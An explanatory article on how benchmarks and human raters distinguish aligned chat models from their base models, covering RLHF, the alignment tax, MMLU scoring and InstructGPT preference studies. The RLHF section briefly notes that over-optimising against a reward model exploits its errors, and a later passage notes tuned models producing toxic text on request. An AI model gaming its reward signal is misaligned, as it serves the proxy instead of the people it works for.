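# Benchmarks that distinguish aligned chat models from their base models

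## What separates a base model from a chat model, and why ordinary tests can miss it

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers make most chat assistants in two stages. First they train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a *base model*. Then they train it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, which produces a *chat model*, called an "aligned" model in many papers. A base model and the chat model trained from it form a *matched pair*. These pairs are useful for evaluation because any real gap between their scores must come from either the later training or how the test was run.

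Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with a single prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, John McCain, a law on internet gambling and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on it, replies that Bush was president, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both replies contain the right name, so a grader who looked only for that would score them the same, though few users would choose the first.

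### How developers turn one into the other

Pretraining, the first stage, rewards only plausible text. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) stress in *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* that "plausible" means statistically likely to follow the preceding text, and that correct answers are a by-product of this training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on different text. Each example pairs an instruction with a good answer. Only the answer's tokens count towards the training loss, so the model learns to write answers, not users' questions. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early chat model, with about 40 contractors and about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

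Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the SFT model. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a single number *r*. The gap between two numbers predicts which answer a person would choose:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%, and if A's reward is one point higher, it is about 73%. Reinforcement learning then shifts the chat model towards answers with high rewards, while a penalty keeps it close to the SFT model. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the raters' preferences, and too much optimisation against it exploits its errors. Lambert also describes a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards,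 in which a program checks the answer to a problem, for example in mathematics. A comparison of base and chat models from 2026 may therefore cover much more training than one from 2023.

Chat models also take their input in a *chat template*, which uses special markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's. During SFT, a good answer always follows the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that marker becomes a signal to answer. Base models usually haven't been trained on these markers. Anyone testing a matched pair must either give both models the template, which is unfamiliar to the base model, or give each model its own format, which makes the inputs differ.

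### What a base model does with a bare question

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four ways base models typically respond to a user's question given without supporting text. They repeat the question, make up more questions, add related context, or answer in a way people dislike, such as incoherently or with little useful content.

These behaviors come from the training text and are not malfunctions. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) attributes the extra questions to lists of questions in that text, where the most likely continuation of one question is another. Chan and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which good textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer to explain the mistake. A base model that has learned this pattern may complete "Answer:" with a wrong option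 and a sound explanation of why it is wrong.

"Base" refers to a stage of training, and models at that stage differ in how often they answer a question rather than merely continue the text. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, without a template. They used the chat model GPT-4o-mini to classify each reply as an answer or a continuation. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time, and Liu and colleagues suspect that their pretraining text already paired questions with answers. Prompt format still mattered a great deal. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% over five mathematics benchmarks with the bare question, 26.5% with Qwen's chat template and 0.0% with a template that introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant. On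 mathematics at least, the gap between base and chat models may be smaller for Qwen2.5 than for DeepSeek.

### How testers put the question and mark the reply

Testers know that base models need help, so they build it into their benchmarks. One form is the *few-shot prompt*, which shows a few solved examples before the real question; a *zero-shot* prompt shows none. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that a base model can have trouble inferring the task from a short prompt, and that solved examples make the task clear.

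The other form is *likelihood scoring*, which does not let the model write at all. For each answer option *a*, made up of tokens a₁ to aₙ, the tester adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to those tokens:

score(a) = Σ log P(aⱼ | question, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

The option with the highest score counts as the model's choice. An option can be a letter from A to D or a full answer. Full answers usually need a correction for length, because the score is a sum of log-probabilities and each additional token lowers it.

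Solved examples and likelihood scoring together do for the base model much of what tuning does for the chat model. The examples show that an answer is due and what form it should take. Likelihood scoring gives the model no chance to ramble, repeat the question or fail to stop, so most of the faults that Lin and colleagues list cannot appear. The test then measures only whether the model gives the right option the higher probability, which it may have learned to do in pretraining. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) separates a model's abilities from its habits, meaning the behaviour it will probably show. Few-shot likelihood tests come closer to measuring the abilities than to measuring the habits a user sees after typing a question.

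The choice of test method can also change a model's score by more than most models differ from each other. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, tested the base model OPT 175B on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue. It scored 79.1% when each option appeared in a separate zero-shot prompt and 30.2%, close to chance, when all the options appeared together in a five-shot prompt formatted like an exam. No single method suits both base and chat models. In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024), LLaMA-7B did poorly when it wrote freely, whereas an instruction-tuned GPT model had its best results that way. Some benchmarks therefore use a different method for each kind of model. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in more than 100 languages, provides likelihood scoring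 for base models and written answers for tuned ones. A difference between two such scores can reflect the methods as well as the models.

When a model writes text, the tester must fix the *decoding settings*, the rules for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step. Sampling draws tokens at random, and the temperature setting controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, which can matter for a base model that tends to repeat itself.

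None of these methods can score a response to a request for a travel blog post, because there is no correct option. For open-ended requests like this, evaluators compare answers from different models. A model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the rater prefers its answer, so it depends on the opposing model and on how ties are counted. The rater may be a person or a language model, called a *judge model*.

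### The Federal Reserve dialogue

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap by comparing LLaMA-13B, a base model, with Vicuna-13B, the same model fine-tuned on conversations between users and a chatbot.

The dialogue opens with a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects. It asks what happens when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds in the secondary market. The options are that the money supply rises, falls or stays the same, or that the purchase affects the discount rate. The user adds, "Output the answer only." Vicuna returns option (A), that the money supply will increase. LLaMA writes that the Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market to increase the money supply. The replies agree on the economics, but LLaMA has ignored the instruction about format.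 A test with likelihood scoring would miss this because the model doesn't write a reply, and a lenient marker would pass both answers.

Then the user asks how this affects daily life and requests three examples. LLaMA repeats its earlier sentence and lists three policy actions without relating them to daily life. The first is increasing the money supply, the second adds lowering the discount rate, and the third repeats the second but mentions the money supply twice. Vicuna explains the effects on the interest people pay for mortgages, car loans and credit cards, on the price of goods such as groceries, and on jobs. GPT-4, as judge, marks LLaMA's answer as repetitive and selects Vicuna's.

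The follow-up exposes the difference because the model no longer has options to choose from, must use the previous turn to work out what "it" refers to, and has to explain something to a person.

Vicuna's answer also contains the mistaken claim that the purchases may push interest rates up. When a central bank buys bonds, their price rises and their yield falls, so borrowing normally becomes cheaper. GPT-4 still called the reply "relevant and accurate". Vicuna's answer was much the better one, and GPT-4 recognized that it was more helpful but missed the factual error. This is a single dialogue that Zheng and colleagues picked as a demonstration, so it can't show how common either result is.

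### The claim that ordinary benchmarks cannot tell the two apart

Zheng and colleagues claim more generally that users strongly prefer chat models to the base models they are built from, yet benchmarks like MMLU and HELM (a suite of tests built by Liang and colleagues) "cannot effectively tell the difference".

The claim could mean that a large rise in preference need not bring a comparable rise in test scores, or, more strongly, that the scores do not separate the two kinds of model at all. The paper's own figures are hard to reconcile with the stronger reading. On five-shot MMLU, LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 and Vicuna-13B 52.1, and tuning the 7B model on the full set of conversations raised its score from 35.2 to 47.1. The figures do fit the weaker reading well. A version of Vicuna-7B tuned on only about 3,000 selected conversations gained two points on MMLU, while its score more than doubled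 on MT-Bench, the paper's own set of questions with answers scored by a judge model.

HELM doesn't fit neatly with the claim that ordinary tests can miss the difference, because Liang and colleagues list "the benefits of instruction-tuning" first among their findings. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a tuned model, led on accuracy, robustness and fairness. A tuned Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters ranked in the top three on each, ahead of most of the larger base models. But the models came from different companies and were trained on different data, so without matched pairs of base and tuned models, nobody can say how much of the lead came from tuning.

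Base models sometimes score higher than their chat versions on ordinary tests. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests, a loss they call an *alignment tax*. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* that which version does better on mathematics depends on the prompt and even the grader. The base version of Qwen3-14B beat the tuned one by 10.8 points under one grader and by 0.8 under another.

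Ordinary tests do seem to detect effects of tuning, but they don't reliably detect the effect that users respond to, partly because their mix of tasks differs from what users ask for. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI's models. About 57% were open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification or question answering, the main tasks in public benchmarks.

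### Three things a benchmark may measure

Users respond to more than one quality in a chat model. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes an agent that does what I instruct from one that does what I intend, and neither is the same as an agent whose output people choose. A benchmark for chat models could therefore measure how well a model follows explicit instructions, how well it serves what the user wanted, or how often people prefer its output.

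In the Federal Reserve dialogue, the user asked for three examples. LLaMA produced three numbered items that were no use to anyone, but a program that only counted items would have passed them. Vicuna followed the instruction, and the judge preferred its answer. It is less clear whether that answer helped the user, since someone deciding when to take out a mortgage would have come away with the direction of interest rates backwards.

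Evaluators often measure what people prefer rather than whether a response serves the user's purpose, because preferences are easier to collect. Ouyang and colleagues set out to train models that act on the user's intention, including unstated wishes such as truthfulness, but their main measure was the preference of hired labelers. They acknowledge that the labelers had not written the prompts and could misread what the writer wanted. Asking the users themselves avoids that problem, but what users prefer may still not benefit them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it, and *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) notes that people can want things that harm them.

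An "aligned" chat model is one that developers have tuned to follow instructions and match the preferences of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues say that the preferences they used came mostly from their labelers and researchers, and do not claim to have captured "human values" more broadly. "Aligned" also does not mean safe in every respect. During training, the InstructGPT labelers put helpfulness first when a user asked for something potentially harmful, and Zheng and colleagues concede that their paper "largely neglects safety". A chat model can win nearly every comparison with its base model and still give confident wrong advice or help with a request it should refuse.

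## Knowledge and reasoning tests given to both models

MMLU, the source of the Federal Reserve question, has four-option questions in 57 subjects. Testers usually give both base and chat models five solved examples and use likelihood scoring.

### How testers score MMLU

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the procedure for a translated version of MMLU, with three examples instead of five. The prompt opens with a line about a knowledgeable AI model that answers multiple-choice questions. Three solved questions follow, each with options labelled A to D, the word "Answer:" and the correct letter. The real question comes last in the same layout, and the prompt ends after "Answer:".

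For each four-choice question, the tester compares the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D as the next token and checks the most likely letter against the answer key. Random guessing would score about 25%.

One multiple-choice question is about what happens to a trained model as the number of training examples goes to infinity. The correct answer is A, lower variance. Suppose a base model gives A a probability of 6%, B 3%, C 2% and D 1%, and spreads the other 88% over tokens that wouldn't answer the question. A chat model might give A 95%. Both models get the mark because the scoring rule compares only the four letters, even though the base model would probably not write a letter if it wrote freely. Solved examples in the prompt shift much of that 88% onto the four letters, since a letter follows "Answer:" in each one. Neither model needs to recognise the prompt as a request to get the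 mark.

MMLU scores depend on the order of the answer options. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) shuffled the options in some runs and always put the correct answer at the same letter in others. These changes altered how the tested models ranked. A difference of a point or two between a base model and its chat version, measured with one ordering of the options, is therefore weak evidence that either knows more.

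### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI compared the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including US university admission tests, 15 advanced high-school exams and three sommelier tests. The prompt included solved problems, each with an explanation that led to the letter of the answer. The model wrote its own explanation at temperature 0.3, and OpenAI either took the letter from that text or had the model fill it in afterwards. This is harder than likelihood scoring because the model has to write out an argument, but the examples still supply the format.

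The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the later training had not substantially altered the base model's capability.

RLHF changed scores on individual exams considerably in both directions. The base model did better on 15 exams and the RLHF model on 13. The RLHF model scored 13.4 points higher in chemistry and 13.3 points lower in microeconomics, but the microeconomics exam has only 30 questions, so that loss amounts to four answers. Overall, the models nearly tie whether exams are weighted equally, as OpenAI did, or by their number of questions. Weighting by questions puts the base model ahead by about 0.2 points, largely because of a medical exam with 1,080 questions on which it scored 77.9% and the RLHF model 74.7%.

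OpenAI left the free-response questions out of this comparison because, it said, its method of collecting the answers probably favoured a model that can follow instructions. The two models therefore tied on a format that OpenAI chose partly because both could handle it. OpenAI evidently considered them close on academic tests, since the 86.4% it published for GPT-4 on MMLU came from the base model.

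### The alignment tax

A year earlier, RLHF had affected InstructGPT's scores less evenly. Ouyang and colleagues found losses on four public tests in particular: SQuADv2, DROP, HellaSwag and translation from French to English. SQuADv2 has questions about a background paragraph, including some that the paragraph does not answer. DROP requires counting or arithmetic with facts from a passage. The table gives the scores of the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included solved examples.

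| Test | Measure | GPT-3 (base) | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | F1 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | F1 | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | Accuracy (%) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | BLEU | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column shows the remedy. During reinforcement learning, the team also kept training the model to predict ordinary pretraining text. The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, was

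E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(d) ]

Here π is the model in training, x a customer's prompt, y the answer the model writes and r the reward model's score. The β term penalizes the model for drifting from the SFT model. The new γ term rewards it for giving high probability to a document d from the pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning episode, which doubled the training time. Raters liked the resulting answers about as much as before.

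A stronger β penalty did not work as a substitute. On the smallest model, raising β to 100 times its usual value did not recover the lost scores, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, and few of those prompts resemble a reading-comprehension exam.

Some of the alignment tax may come from answer style. F1 combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference's words that the model produced. If the reference is "25 to 44" and the model writes "the age group 25 to 44", it has produced every required word, but only three of its six words match, so F1 falls to 67%. A model that has learned to answer in full phrases loses points this way even when it reads the passage correctly. The DROP results are consistent with this explanation, since the version with pretraining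 updates trailed GPT-3 by 12.3 points without examples and by 1.9 with four solved passages to imitate. Style cannot explain the HellaSwag loss, which was the smallest of the four, because the team scored that test by likelihood.

Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported that the effect of RLHF on test scores depends on model size. Anthropic's small models scored lower on a wide range of tests after RLHF. Its models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before when given no solved examples, and equally well when given some. InstructGPT doesn't follow that pattern. When trained with RLHF alone and tested with solved examples, all three sizes lost points on all four tests, and the largest model lost the most on each. The two companies used different data and training methods, so size can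 be only part of the explanation.

The tax does not always come from the same stage of training. With solved examples in the prompt, the SFT version of the largest InstructGPT model lost about four points on SQuADv2, and RLHF alone increased the loss to almost 18. In models tuned for mathematics, however, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that SFT lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by four to eight points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged.

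### Eight matched pairs and twenty attempts

Munjal and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, testing 16 models in eight matched pairs, from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. They used GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems), Math-500 (500 harder problems) and MedCalc (about 1,000 clinical calculations of 55 types). They measured *pass@20*, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in twenty attempts.

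The table gives the chat model's score minus the base model's, in percentage points, so a negative number means the base model did better. Instructions or examples led all the models to reason step by step.

| Pair | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | Math-500, standard grader | Math-500, Math-Verify | MedCalc, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.7 | +2.6 | +3.0 | +5.2 | −12.3 |
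| SmolLM-3B | −14.5 | −3.2 | +14.2 | +11.6 | −22.6 |
| Llama3-3B | +5.2 | +7.4 | +38.2 | +30.6 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −29.7 | +3.1 | −12.4 | 0.0 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | −30.7 | +1.2 | −10.8 | −0.8 | −9.9 |
| Llama3-70B | −32.7 | −3.9 | +7.2 | +3.6 | −6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −26.7 | −1.3 | +5.4 | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | −31.2 | −2.1 | +0.4 | −0.4 | −6.1 |

Munjal and colleagues read the first column as a sign that tuned models rely on particular prompts more than on their own reasoning. But without examples, the five largest chat models solved only 58% to 70% of the GSM8K problems, while the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, solved 85%. With eight examples, the same five solved between 91% and 98%. It is hard to believe that a trillion-parameter model needs eight worked examples to do grade-school arithmetic. The form of the answers, or how the team collected them,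 seems a better explanation for the low scores.

Chat models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a strict data format, and the team ran a repair program on malformed output. Base models could write in any format, and a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, extracted the first final answer it found. This was sensible because base models have not learned to follow format instructions, but it means that only the chat models could lose marks by breaking the format.

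### How a grader can create a gap

Math-500 scores also depend on the grader. The reference answers are in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, and a program checks whether the model's answer is equivalent to them. Munjal and colleagues checked some cases by hand and found that the Math-Verify grader had rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model used a different LaTeX command for the fraction. Both graders had rejected a plain "C" where the reference had the letter in brackets inside a text command.

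Regrading the same answers with Math-Verify, the second grader, nearly eliminated the Qwen3-14B base model's lead. The base model's score fell from 88.8% to 85.2%, a loss of 18 problems, while the chat model's rose from 78.0% to 84.4%, a gain of 32. For Qwen3-8B, the base model's 12.4-point lead disappeared completely. The large gains from tuning in the two 3-billion-parameter pairs remained under Math-Verify, which makes them more credible.

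The paper also reports much lower scores on Math-Perturb Hard, a set of 279 problems altered so that memorised solution patterns no longer work. The chat version of Qwen3-14B scored 78.0% on Math-500 but 39.8% on Math-Perturb Hard, or 84.4% and 68.1% when graded with Math-Verify. Munjal and colleagues take such drops as evidence that the gains from tuning are brittle. But they give no base-model scores on the altered problems, so the base models' scores may have dropped just as much.

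### Unequal sampling and repeated rows

The method of sampling is a more serious problem for the comparison. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@20 = 1 − (1 − p)^20

A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt would solve 88% of such problems if it had twenty attempts and only one had to be correct. If it gave the same answer every time, the extra attempts would not help.

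Munjal and colleagues sampled the chat models at a temperature of 0.05, which is close to greedy decoding. At that setting, a token with a probability of 60% is chosen more than 3,000 times as often as one with 40%, so the twenty attempts will often be nearly identical. For the base models they used *CoT decoding*, which takes the most likely candidates for the first token and continues greedily from each, so all twenty attempts start differently. In effect, the study compares a base model's best of twenty varied attempts with something close to a chat model's single attempt. The paper leaves equal sampling for both to future work and makes no causal claims about tuning.

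Varied guessing could greatly raise a model's results on MedCalc, because many clinical risk scores are small whole numbers and twenty varied guesses will often include the right one. On the diagnosis questions, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 93.3%, while the chat version of Kimi-K2, which has more than a thousand times as many parameters, scored 68.3%. The smaller model's lead may come from the variety of its guesses rather than better medical knowledge.

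Some of the MedCalc figures also look like copying errors. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, which come from different developers, have identical scores in six of seven categories and nearly identical scores in the seventh (85.42 and 86.25), even though they scored 86.5% and 56.7% on GSM8K without examples. All eight figures for the base Qwen3-0.6B with one solved example also match those for the base Qwen3-8B with no example. At least one row in each matching pair is probably wrong, which casts doubt on the 33-point gap for Llama3-3B, the largest in the MedCalc column.

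The GSM8K result with eight examples holds up best against these objections. The base model scored higher in four of the eight pairs and the chat model in the other four. Only the Llama3-3B pair differed by more than four points.

### Tests without options or instructions

To avoid multiple choice, Sharma and colleagues use a program that takes scientific papers, finds sentences about a topic and cuts each one off just before a technical term. In one example from AI research, the text breaks off after "the use of an Experience", and the missing word is "Replay". The tester then finds the missing word's rank among the model's possible next tokens, where first is best. The measure uses ranks because tuning can change how concentrated a model's probabilities are without changing their order.

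Sharma and colleagues compared base and chat versions from six model families on papers about AI, economics, population biology and the physics of society. Tuning generally worsened the rank of the correct term, though the effect varied widely by family and field. They call this an alignment tax on knowledge of the field. But the test favours base models, because pretraining teaches a model to continue text such as scientific papers, while tuning trains it to do something else. A chat model may still know the term and produce it when a user asks.

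*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tests a different kind of knowledge. It turns ten sets of US population data, on matters such as income, health and crime, into questions like whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. The correct response is a proportion. For open models, the paper compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" with the survey; for closed models, it estimates those probabilities by repeating the question many times. The models did poorly overall.

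Tuning could raise or lower this score. A chat model is more likely to treat the prompt as a question, which should help, but it may also put too much probability on one answer. If a quarter of 16-year-olds had used marijuana, a model that put 99% on "no" would give the likelier answer for any one teenager but greatly underestimate the share who had used it.

### Why Olmo 3 has a separate suite for base models

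*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses separate sets of tests for the base and tuned versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers built *OlmoBaseEval*, a collection of 43 tasks, to guide the training of the base model. They assess the tuned models on another suite that adds instruction following and chat.

Their main reason is practical. Developers choose training data by comparing many small models, and small models often score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple choice. Two data recipes can then look equally bad when one is better. For small models, OlmoBaseEval therefore replaces accuracy with *bits per byte*:

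bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) / bytes in the answer

A lower negative log-probability for the right answer is better. Suppose a model raises its probability for the right answer from 5% to 20% while a wrong answer stays at 30%. Accuracy is zero both times, but the negative log-probability of the right answer has fallen by two bits, so the developers can see the progress.

They also measured noise by checking how much each score varied across the last 50 saved versions of an earlier model. They dropped some yes-or-no tests, such as BoolQ, because models tended to swing between answering mostly yes and mostly no. They used 23,000 scores from 70 models to group tasks that produced similar rankings of the models.

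The suite includes five reading and trivia tests, each in a short-answer and a multiple-choice form. Some base models score much lower on the short-answer form. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, Gemma 3 27B scored 12.4 with short answers and 95.8 with multiple choice, while Olmo 3 32B scored 74.1 and 96.4. The two models look equally good at reading in the multiple-choice form. A tester who compared a base model's short answers with a chat model's could easily mistake this effect of format for a gain from tuning.

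Ettinger and colleagues want the base suite to reveal abilities that later training can bring out, and there is some evidence that base scores can do so. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, base models with a higher pass@k on mathematics (the same measure as pass@20, with *k* attempts) generally also had a higher pass@k after reinforcement learning. Pretraining and later training are also less distinct than they were for GPT-3. The Olmo developers deliberately added instruction data and worked reasoning late in pretraining, so their base model has already seen some of what a chat model learns from.

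### When the scores come apart

The widest credible gaps appear on tests of skills that tuning has trained. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which its developers tuned to reason at length before answering, scored 96.2% on MATH, while its base model scored 43.8%. On MMLU, the base model scored between 70.8% and 84.0% in four groups of subjects, and the tuned model scored 86.4% overall. These differences are approximate because the scores come from different suites, but no change of grader in Munjal and colleagues' results had an effect close to the 52-point gap on MATH. After reasoning training, a mathematics test can distinguish a tuned model from its base by the tuned model's higher score, while scores on tests of recalled knowledge change much less.

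Base models can score higher in narrower cases, such as when tuning has damaged an ability the developers did not protect, as RLHF alone did to InstructGPT's translation, or when the test consists of continuing raw text. When both models are given solved examples and the questions require knowledge from pretraining, their scores will probably differ by a few points in either direction.

Large gaps on written answers without examples should be checked before they are attributed to tuning. On GSM8K, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 30.7 points higher than the chat version without examples, but the chat version scored 1.2 points higher when the prompt included eight solved examples.

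## Paid raters comparing answers from base and tuned models

Evaluators can get closer to what users notice by showing people answers from both kinds of model and asking which is better. Ouyang and colleagues did this with InstructGPT and its base model, GPT-3, using requests from OpenAI's customers. They also tried to measure how much of the base model's disadvantage came from the prompt.

### The prompts and the raters

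The prompts came from customers who had used an early version of InstructGPT on a web page where OpenAI let people try its models. Open-ended writing, such as stories, advertisements and emails, made up 45.6% of the reward model's prompts. Open questions made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4%, rewriting 6.6%, summaries 4.2% and classification 3.5%.

OpenAI took the 3,196 test prompts from roughly 1,800 customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, so InstructGPT could not benefit from having already learned a particular customer's task. It still had the advantage of training on requests from the same web page.

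The main raters came from the team of about 40 contractors who had produced the training data. OpenAI hired them through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The test checked, among other things, whether they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35 and nearly 90% had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%.

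### Helpful, honest and harmless

Raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality. They also answered yes-or-no questions about whether the model attempted the right task, obeyed explicit constraints such as a two-paragraph limit, and invented information. They noted whether the answer contained sexual or violent content, gave harmful advice, or would suit a customer assistant. They then ranked all the answers to the prompt, with ties allowed.

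The criteria behind this form resemble those in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which defines an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, keeps to the point and asks for details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information, expresses the right amount of uncertainty and does not overstate its abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts. These aims can conflict, for example when a user asks for help hurting someone.

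Ouyang and colleagues had to adapt two of the criteria. Honesty depends on whether a model's answer matches what it "believes", which nobody could inspect, so they measured truthfulness instead. They also replaced a question about whether an answer was "potentially harmful" with more specific questions about content, because raters had to speculate about how someone would use the answer.

OpenAI prioritized helpfulness during training, but for the final evaluation it told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks. Raters could choose a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not high-stakes, as medical advice is. In borderline cases, OpenAI told them to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That guideline suits InstructGPT better than GPT-3, since only InstructGPT was trained as an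 assistant.

### Giving GPT-3 a better prompt

A base model can lose a comparison because it doesn't treat the prompt as a request, even if it could do the task. Ouyang and colleagues therefore tested GPT-3 both with the customer's prompt alone and with a few-shot prefix that put it into "instruction-following" mode. Two of the researchers competed to write the prefix, each spending an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and submitting two attempts, and the winner was chosen by reward model score. The gap that remained with the prefix is better evidence than the gap without it that tuning improved the answers themselves.

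The other main comparison was with the SFT model, which shows what reinforcement learning added. The table also includes versions of GPT-3 tuned on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. All the models have 175 billion parameters, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Opponent | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix | 71 ± 4% |
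| SFT model | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

The prefix, which took an hour to find, closed about half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. This estimate uses the reward model's formula, in which an 85% chance of preference corresponds to a difference of 1.73 between two rewards, and a 71% chance to a difference of 0.90. The estimate is rough because the results are not fully consistent with a single scale. The SFT model did better overall than GPT-3 with the prefix, yet InstructGPT beat both about equally often.

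The test prompts could still have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for an earlier version of it. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 models. These prompts often gave the model text to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that stopped at three. The results did not change significantly, so the base model's poor fit with instructions cannot explain the whole gap.

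Raters also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the prefix. The smaller model almost certainly knew much less, so this result suggests that raters' preferences in this kind of test depend more on whether a model answers the request than on how much it knows.

### What improved besides overall preference

Raters' answers to the yes-or-no questions help explain the preference. InstructGPT attempted the right task more often than GPT-3 and was better at obeying explicit constraints. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT models invented information 21% of the time, about half the 41% rate for GPT-3 models. These tasks made up about 12% of the test prompts.

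The evidence on harmlessness is weaker. Sexual content, violence and the other harms on the form were too rare in customers' requests to show significant differences. In a separate test with prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, raters found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but about as toxic when the prompt gave no such instruction. Tuning had made the model more responsive to instructions, so it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for it.

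### Do other raters agree?

The raters had helped to train InstructGPT, so it might have learned their particular tastes. To check this, OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same two companies. These raters had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group had.

The contractors who had produced training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and the new contractors agreed on 77.3%. OpenAI also divided the training contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of people in those four groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of people in the remaining group with 69.6%. The preferences therefore carried over well to similar workers. Since the training contractors and the new contractors came from the same companies,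 the test cannot show whether the preferences would carry over to the public.

Agreement among raters probably depends on how different the answers are. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of open models, reports that when raters compared chat models, they agreed less if the models were closely matched than if there was a clear winner. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a statistic where 1 is perfect. Comparisons with a base model given no help should be among the easier ones to judge.

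### What the FLAN and T0 comparison says about public datasets

FLAN and T0 combine existing public language datasets with written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. In the quality ratings on customers' prompts, both models beat plain GPT-3 and roughly matched GPT-3 with the prefix, but they fell short of the SFT model, which was trained on only about 13,000 prompts.

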